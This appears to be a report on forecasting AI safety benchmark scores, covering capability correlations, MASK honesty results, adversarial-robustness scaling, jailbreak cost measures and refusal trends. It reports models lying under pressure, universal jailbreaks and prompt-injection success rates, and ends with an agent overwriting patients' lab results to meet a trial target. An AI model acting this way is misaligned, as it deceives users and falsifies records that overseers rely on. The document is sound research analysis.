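AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers in late 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The survey included five capability benchmarks:

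| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench uses a scale on which 1 matches a solution by human experts, rather than percentages. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. This is much better than assuming no change, but the comparison somewhat overstates the forecasters' accuracy because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, raising the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. A forecast of no change from the new SWE-bench Verified record would have missed by 9 points, only slightly more than the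 forecasters' 7.

The SWE-bench Verified score also fell short of its forecast, by almost twice as many points as the robustness score had in 2022. Faulty test items don't fully explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI estimates that they make up 5–10% of the benchmark and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks. Evidently, capability scores can also fall below forecasts, even those made by people who expect rapid progress.

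The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do. Forecasts of refusal or honesty scores have the same problem, except that developers have a reason to publish good scores and leave out bad ones.

The nearest the survey came to safety was a set of four questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings:

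| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three resolved questions give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by. The questions also concern dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, rather than whether it would refuse. The persuasion question shows the risk of forecasting a measure that a company defines, since the company can drop the measure before the forecast resolves.

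AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which can't be scored in full until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who placed third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly extended the trend. The record had already reached 174 by November 11, 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Cotra's published forecasts for the year also cover company revenue, public opinion and the chance that humans irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems (0.5%), but no robustness, honesty or refusal benchmark.

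## Which safety scores rise with general capability

If a safety score depends closely on general capability, a forecast of capability can also be used to forecast the safety score. The method of Pimpale and colleagues, which forecasts general ability and predicts benchmark scores from it, could therefore work for safety benchmarks, but only where the correlation with capability is strong. The correlation is strong for some benchmarks and close to zero for others, and on a few, more capable models do markedly worse.

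### How *Safetywashing* measured the link

The fullest set of correlations is in *Safetywashing*, where Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with general capability across 26 chat models. They wanted to know which safety scores a developer could raise just by building a stronger model, and then advertise as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH.
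2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component of the columns, the kind of weighted combination that Pimpale and colleagues called PC-1. A model's value on it is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. It is 100% for identical rankings, −100% for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

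The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks, so a single capability score summarizes them fairly well. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

In the table, a higher score always means a safer or better model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For the calibration and image tests, the measure of capability is plain accuracy.

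| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A grading model likes the answers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the answers | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
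| Calibration, Brier score | It is accurate and well calibrated | 95.5% |
| Calibration error alone | It is well calibrated | 20.1% |
| Adversarial NLI | It answers questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | It copes with typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists prompts meant to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model | The same | −42.8% |
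| Jailbreaks found by gradient search | The same | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | It classifies naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | It withstands tiny deliberate changes to images | −41.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | The same for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

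For comparison, Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% among the capability benchmarks themselves. By that standard, MT-Bench counts as a capability test and Chatbot Arena nearly does, which is consistent with Pimpale and colleagues' use of Arena ratings to measure general ability.

The yardstick is somewhat too low, though, because it compares single tests with each other, whereas the 78.7% compares a single test with a combination of twelve, which contains less noise. The combination captures 70.8% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. The correlations for TruthfulQA and ETHICS are close to that figure, MT-Bench's is a little below it, and Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

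Tests of "robustness" differ widely in how their scores relate to general capability. AdvGLUE adds typos and paraphrases to an older language test. Its scores correlated with capability at least as strongly as scores on the corresponding parts of the unaltered test, which had a correlation of 61.7%. Resistance to jailbreaks fell somewhat as capability rose, and so did resistance to small image changes like those in RobustBench.

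For forecasting, the size of a correlation matters more than its sign. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and correct answers lower the score. Its correlation with capability is −87.5%, so a capability forecast predicts the falling WMDP score at least as well as it predicts the rising score on ETHICS. Ren and colleagues describe the −49.9% correlation for MACHIAVELLI as low because they were looking for scores that a developer could raise by building a stronger model, but it is moderately useful for forecasting.

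All these figures are imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 57–90% for MT-Bench. For a measured correlation of 40%, below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, the interval would run from 0 to 69%. Some of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

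TruthfulQA rewards correct answers, so a model can raise its score by learning more facts. Honesty means saying what one believes, even if the belief is wrong. MASK, the honesty test described in the first section, scores honesty separately from accuracy, which is how often the model's belief is true.

In the MASK study, Ren and colleagues compared both scores with the computing power used to train 27 models. Accuracy had a correlation of 87.3% with training compute, and honesty had one of −59.9%. The Qwen 2.5 family, whose names give their size in billions of parameters, follows the same pattern:

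| Model | Accuracy | Lies | Openly honest answers | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 46.8% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.4% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |

The largest model lied about three times as often as the smallest. Much of this increase occurs because MASK doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, which happens more often with small models. The last column excludes these cases and evasive answers, and it still rises, but far less steeply.

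Ren and colleagues found something similar across all their models. Excluding the cases without a belief weakened the negative correlation but did not remove it. When they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run, no correlation remained. The safest reading is that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, and possibly less honest.

Accuracy and honesty can therefore move in opposite directions. A more knowledgeable model knows more facts that it could misstate, and knowing them doesn't make it resist pressure to do so. Many of MASK's prompts also assign a role or task that calls for a falsehood. A model that follows instructions better may comply more readily, although MASK can't separate this from a willingness to deceive.

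Honesty can also change while knowledge stays the same. Adding a short instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by about 12 points and Llama 2 13B's by about 9. Training for honesty could presumably produce a larger gain, and a forecast based on capability would not predict any of it.

Results for newer models are consistent with this. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished items, three strong models from spring 2025 have very different honesty scores: 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, 55.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.5% for DeepSeek V3. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on MASK, while the coding model under assessment scored around 45%, similar to the remaining models in the comparison.

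On the leaderboard, 25–35% of a model's responses are evasive or have no clear belief behind them, so even a high honesty score includes many answers that aren't openly honest. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that lies of omission also count as evasion, so a model loses no points for misleading people by leaving out the truth.

The independent replication *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* suggests that some newer models don't follow the old honesty trend, though it is a preview without detailed figures. Accuracy still rises with training compute across its seven newer models. Most of the seven are about as honest as the old trend would predict, or less honest. Two are much more honest than predicted, and they are also among the most accurate.

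*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for government use in Dutch, also had mixed results. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) but the lowest honesty score (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Yet across all the models, factuality and honesty had a weak positive relationship. A forecaster who expects capability to grow can reasonably predict higher factuality scores, but it is uncertain whether honesty scores will rise or fall.

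### Correlations among models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole *Safetywashing* analysis on current models. The nearest attempt, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. It compared this average with how well models resisted jailbreaks and how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios.

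The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025. It rose to 0.34 when the researchers expanded the sample to 41 models, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60. The negative correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore have turned positive, but the two studies used different attacks as well as different models. The rise from 0.08 to 0.34 could also be due to chance.

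More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in the original sample, with a correlation of −0.44. In the larger sample, the correlation was −0.16, with an interval of −0.54 to 0.22. Safe behavior varied widely among models of similar capability, from 19% of decisions for DeepSeek-V3 to 70% for Grok 4.3 and 99% for o3-mini.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. One of their tests asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The choice of metric can also affect whether a test seems to measure capability. For the same 20 models, a score that also gives credit for recognizing unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU.

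Other recent studies disagree about the strength of the link:

- *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines 37 behaviours into a general alignment score. Its correlation with capability is 0.72 across 19 models, which leaves an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.
- *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models resort to harmful tools in simulated tasks. The correlation between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings is only about 0.10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the least safe despite its high rating.

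Part of the difference may be statistical, because averaging over 37 behaviours removes much of the noise in each one, which tends to raise the correlation. The two studies also measure different things, and newer work gives little reason to expect different safety tests to agree.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, whereas capability benchmarks gave similar rankings even when they were meant to measure different abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in eight safety benchmarks across 134 models, and three factors explained 77%. The factor behind TruthfulQA had almost no correlation (0.01) with how strictly models refuse requests.

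The 56-benchmark study confirms one result from *Safetywashing* about BBQ, a test of social bias. The text gives the answer to some BBQ questions, while for others the right response is that nobody can tell. In 2024, scores on the first kind had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and scores on the second −37.3%. Among the newer models, overall BBQ accuracy again matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. A forecast of BBQ accuracy based on capability might therefore do well, but it would provide little information about bias.

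Other safety scores may sometimes predict a safety score better than capability does. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) removes the part of each alignment score that capability can predict. A single component still explains 28.8% of what remains, compared with 15–21% in random data, and scores on some tests help predict scores on others. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of compliance with harmful requests after adjusting for capability. The interval was very wide (0.17 to 0.97), and the correlation is probably strong because both tests measure much the same behaviour.

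### What a correlation is worth to a forecaster

Suppose that safety scores follow capability along a straight line, with some scatter around it. If the correlation is r and a forecaster knows a new model's capability exactly, the standard deviation of the error in the predicted safety score is √(1 − r²) times the spread of safety scores across models. Rank correlations fit this formula only approximately, but it gives a fair idea of their value:

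| Correlation, ignoring its sign | Example | Spread left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | WMDP, biology | 48% |
| 0.787 | MT-Bench | 62% |
| 0.621 | Chatbot Arena | 78% |
| 0.40 | Threshold for "low" in *Safetywashing* | 92% |
| 0.34 | Resistance to jailbreaks, 41 models | 94% |
| 0.10 | PropensityBench | 99.5% |

The correlation of 0.787 in the second row explains 62% of the variance but narrows the error bars by only 38%, because their width depends on the standard deviation, 62% of which remains. Halving the error bars requires a correlation of 0.87.

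The error in the capability forecast comes on top. If that error has a standard deviation of e, measured in units of the spread in capability across models, then:

error in the safety forecast = spread in safety × √(1 − r² + r²e²)

Suppose a safety score averages 60 across models, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A forecaster expects the next model's capability to be 1.5 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.5. If the correlation between capability and the safety score is 0.787, the predicted safety score is 60 + 0.787 × 1.5 × 10, or about 72. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so an 80% interval runs from about 62 to 81.

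With a correlation of 0.40, the prediction is 66 and the interval runs from 54 to 78. This 24-point interval is barely narrower than the 26-point interval from a forecast that ignores capability. If e reaches 1, the capability forecast doesn't narrow the interval, whatever the correlation.

This calculation is optimistic because it ignores uncertainty in the line. *Safetywashing* also covers models from the very small to the fairly large, whereas leading developers' current models are much closer in capability. If the spread in capability were half as large and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.787 would drop to 0.54. The errors would be the same size in points, but capability would explain less of the difference in scores between leading models.

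A correlation also doesn't indicate how far a score will move. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed across the models in *Safetywashing*, despite a correlation of −49.9% with capability. For such a score, a forecast of no change may be about as accurate as one based on capability.

### Whether the correlations will last

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the *Safetywashing* results to readers of the forum LessWrong. A commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations may describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Later models are more capable, but their developers have probably also given them more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, for instance, the negative correlations for WMDP would turn positive.

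In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the choice of models. The researchers do not claim that the correlations will persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. They see the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which problems will remain as models grow, and recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

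The objection matters less for forecasting than for explanation. A forecaster can use a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as developers keep increasing capability and safety training together. But forecasters would get no warning from a capability forecast if developers stopped doing so.

The correlation between a safety score and general capability can reverse. Early studies of TruthfulQA found that larger models did worse because they repeated more misconceptions. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have predicted a decline, but by 2024 the largest models did best. adamk and colleagues thought the correlation for sycophancy might reverse in the same way.

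adamk also suggested calculating correlations among models with similar training, or within a single family, to reduce the influence of safety training. Wang and colleagues have since done so for six developers:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
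| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, more capable models tended to be safer on both measures, while at Google, Meta and Mistral they tended to be less safe. None of the twelve correlations would pass a standard significance test by itself. With only four models, two unrelated rankings match perfectly or reverse perfectly one time in twelve. The table is therefore weak evidence that developers differ in this respect, but it does not support the idea that one correlation applies to all of them.

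*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher MMLU scores went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model that was unusually good at a language was no better than expected at resisting attacks in it. The original correlation came from general differences between models and between languages, which could include differences in safety training.

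Knowing who built a model helps predict safety scores that general capability doesn't. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability in their expanded sample, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining differences between models in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and for more than half in resisting jailbreaks. A forecaster could therefore start from a developer's earlier scores, although most developers have released too few models to fit a trend with much confidence.

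## Scaling experiments on adversarial robustness

Correlations across released models mix the effects of size, data, safety training and developers' choices. Researchers separate these effects with scaling experiments, in which they train many models in the same way, vary one quantity at a time and measure how robustness changes. If robustness were a stable function of training compute, a forecaster could convert a compute forecast into a robustness forecast. Researchers have found such a function for small images, and it implies very slow progress. The results for language models are much less regular and depend heavily on the attacker.

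### A fitted law for CIFAR-10

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier robust. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to label the changed picture correctly. Because of this search, each step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The method also needs far more pictures than the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 provides for training, so researchers add millions of synthetic ones.

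Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted an equation for the loss, an error measure that combines performance on altered and unaltered pictures. If the synthetic pictures were as good as real ones, it would be:

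loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The exponents are small, so doubling the size of the model reduces the first term by only 15%. Halving both of the first two terms requires a model 18 times as large and 20 times as many images. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it increases about 370-fold. Increasing N or D does not reduce the final term, 0.48.

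The researchers convert loss to accuracy under attack with a straight line, accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. Combining the two equations gives these predictions:

| Training compute, in operations | Best synthetic pictures available in 2024 | Perfect synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^21, about what their best model used | 74% | 78% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

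These predictions are for a slightly weaker attack than the one on the RobustBench leaderboard, where scores would be about 1 point lower.

With the images available in 2024, about 7,000 times as much compute, or nearly 13 doublings, would raise robust accuracy by 6 points. If the compute used on this problem doubled every six months, it would rise by about one point a year, so the Hypermind forecast of a 4-point gain in ten months required better methods as well as more compute.

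The law accurately predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that the earlier record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They therefore used the same compute to train a model less than a third the size on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. A bigger training run then reached 73.71%, a record in 2024. These tests are more convincing than a close fit to old data, but they cover a tiny part of the range in the table.

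The law also describes only one training method and one type of network. Forecasters can't use it to predict when someone will find a better method, or how much anyone will spend on classifying small images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. They conclude that meaningful progress requires more efficient algorithms and better network designs. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of compute would be little help in predicting leaderboard scores.

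### The 90% ceiling and the human check

The simulations of S-curves gave good reason to distrust fitted ceilings, and this one also depends on the choice of equation. Another equation in the same study, in which low-quality pictures can limit the benefit of more data, replaces the 0.48 with 0.52 and lowers the ceiling from about 90% to 87%.

The researchers could check the fitted ceiling by having people look at the classifier's failures, a check that forecasters of solar power don't have. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team labelled those pictures and averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling.

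The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid for reasons such as the object no longer being recognizable or a horse really having come to look like a dog. Without these pictures, the classifier's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average rises to 96.46%. Removing them would therefore add almost as many points to the classifier's score as the 7,000-fold increase in compute.

The close match between 90% and 90.46% is probably partly luck. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures. The attack also targeted this particular classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on more robust networks produced pictures that fooled people more often, so the share of invalid pictures may change as classifiers improve. For a forecast on the logit scale, 90% still seems a better ceiling than 100%, but a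 forecaster should allow for an error of several points.

### Size alone in language models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran similar experiments on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024). The experiments covered Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Six tasks required a choice between two answers, such as whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or whether two passwords match. A seventh, StrongREJECT, tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

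The experiments measured the attack success rate, which is the share of items a model handled correctly before the attack that it got wrong after it. Robust accuracy also counts items the model would have got wrong anyway, so it can rise just because the model has become more capable. The attack success rate removes most of that effect.

Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on a task comparing the lengths of words. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger size seemed to help on two of the four classification tasks.

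Chance also had a large effect. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier version of FAR.AI's work, repeated the experiment with different random seeds and with snapshots from slightly earlier in a model's training. These changes should hardly matter, but they could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. A forecaster who knew only that the next model would be twice as large could therefore have predicted almost nothing about its robustness.

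On StrongREJECT, by contrast, every increase in model size improved robustness. The models in that test had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a more recent study of three Qwen 2.5 models, reports that the benefit of a larger model depends on the type of attack, so size is again an unreliable guide to robustness.

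### Adversarial training and the attacker's budget

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect than model size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

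A developer's decision to begin such training could therefore change a robustness score more than years of growth in model size. A trend fitted only to earlier scores would not predict the jump, and one fitted to scores from before and after it might extrapolate the jump as if it were continuing growth.

Part of the protection carried over to attacks not included in the training. When Howe and colleagues changed the attack slightly, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. Training didn't reliably protect models of any size against a less familiar type of attack.

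FAR.AI's two versions also report conflicting results for models trained against a weak attack and then tested against a strong one. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, only the larger models clearly benefited, whereas in the later experiments the small models gained more. The set-ups differed somewhat, but a relation that reverses between two studies by the same group is a poor basis for a forecast.

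The most regular relation was with the attacker's compute. The more compute an attack used, the more often it succeeded, and the rate rose smoothly for both untrained and adversarially trained models. Howe and colleagues used this to compare the two sides. For the spam task, they calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training:

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

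For every model size they studied, s was below 1. Suppose it is 0.5. If the defender doubles the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much compute to maintain the same success rate. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it succeeds more often than before.

For a given amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that pattern continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from small spam filters, and the defender's position is weaker when the attack is unfamiliar. The experiments also tested only one kind of adversarial training, so other defences could give different results.

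Even if s is stable, a forecaster would have to predict the attacker's compute as well as the defender's. Suppose the two forecasts have independent errors of the same size on a logarithmic scale. If s is 0.5, the defender's error is weighted by half, so it contributes a quarter as much variance as the attacker's. Uncertainty about the attacker's compute then accounts for four fifths of the variance in the balance between attacker and defender. Developers sometimes disclose their spending, but nobody publishes a time series of what attackers spend.

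### Scores that a new attack can lower

A robustness score covers only the attacks that someone has tried, so adding a new attack to the test can lower the score but never raise it. A forecast based on originally published scores will tend to overestimate how well models do against later attacks.

Cost records have measurement errors too, but no later discovery by an adversary can change what solar modules cost in 2013. The random walk for costs also assumes that the size of the next shock doesn't depend on recent progress, whereas attackers respond to defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks and defences as evolving together. A large gain in robustness could attract attacks that later reverse it, which would make past volatility a poor guide to future volatility.

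Measured robustness also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The International AI Safety Report (2025) says that success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, declined over time. But Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7%. The same system would then look 93% robust after one attempt, 50% robust after ten and almost 0% robust after a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, and some targets may resist all of them, so the last figure is probably too pessimistic. Forecasters still shouldn't combine one-attempt and ten-attempt success rates in a single trend.

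Different testers can also reach opposite results on models released together. In July 2026, FAR.AI's automated tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, that is, no single method that gets past its safeguards for most harmful requests of a given kind. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for such methods in the GPT-5.6 models. Yet *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The testers may have examined different versions of the safeguards, but a forecaster predicting whether a model "resists universal jailbreaks" still has to name the tester.

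### Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

An alternative is to measure the effort needed to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on one system and more than 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference.

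Effort has no upper limit, and a doubling means the same thing anywhere on the scale. A forecaster can therefore model its logarithm as a random walk with drift, as with costs, and doesn't need the logit, which has problems near 100%.

Two measurements are not enough for this, however. Extrapolating from them would multiply the effort by 42 every six months, giving about 300 hours after another half-year and 12,000 hours, or six working years, after a full year. These numbers look absurd, and the formula can't put an interval around them because a single change provides an estimate of the drift but not of the volatility.

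The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends partly on luck. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of trying, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in twenty. So the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the Institute may have chosen this pair because it showed a large improvement.

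The UK AI Security Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of request one measures. In the Institute's work, Davies reports that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed systems. In 2026, The Decoder reported that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but that was for cyberattack requests, so it can't serve as the next point in the biology series.

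General capability hardly helps to predict how well models resist attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a science test, with their robustness to attacks from a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variance in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. A forecaster would therefore do better to predict that investment than to predict capability.

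*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated tools. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

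| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful content and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | About 40 |
| Four leading models in July 2026 | $58 | More than $14,000 | More than 240 |

The hours and dollars come from different tests, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Even so, the gap between developers at one date seems larger than the six-month improvement the Institute reported. A series that tracks the best or average model could therefore change a lot when a single developer changes its policy, so a series for one developer would be more informative.

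For the best-defended models, the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack. If a tester spends $14,000 without finding one, the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. A forecaster who treats the bound as the actual cost will underestimate these models' robustness, and one who drops them will be left with the weak models. Statisticians have methods for such data, but the simple cost formula assumes exact values.

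The results an attacker gets from an hour of work or a dollar of computing can also change. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, and once someone publishes a method, the next attacker may need almost no time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Attackers will also get more from each hour and dollar as their tools improve.

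As with robust accuracy, distinguishing better safeguards from better attacks requires retesting an older model. This may be impossible with a closed system, because the developer may have changed the filters around the model or withdrawn it.

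## Refusal, honesty and conduct across successive models

Several research groups have each run the same test on older and newer models, which removes the effect of changing tests and attacks. Across the field, newer models tend to comply less often with harmful instructions. But a developer's new model is often no safer than the one it replaces, and a few are much less safe.

### A falling violation rate across 72 models

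The clearest trend comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which tested language models as controllers of a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. The model could either refuse or plan a series of actions using the robot's 11 skills. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

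The models were released between January 2024 and April 2026. Their violation rates averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61. If dates and rates follow a joint normal distribution, this correlation means that the newer of two randomly chosen models has the lower violation rate about 72% of the time.

Some of this trend probably comes from the mix of proprietary and open-weight models. Proprietary models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models, and the correlation with release date was weaker within each group (−0.40 and −0.46). Violation rates fell consistently for Claude and GPT models, while rates for Gemini and Qwen models showed a weaker trend or fluctuated.

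### Nine models and their successors

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target when nobody asks them to break any. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives the agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 in the database qualify, and another 25 fall just outside the limit on a lab result. One model, Minimax-M2.7, called those 25 results data entry errors and overwrote them.

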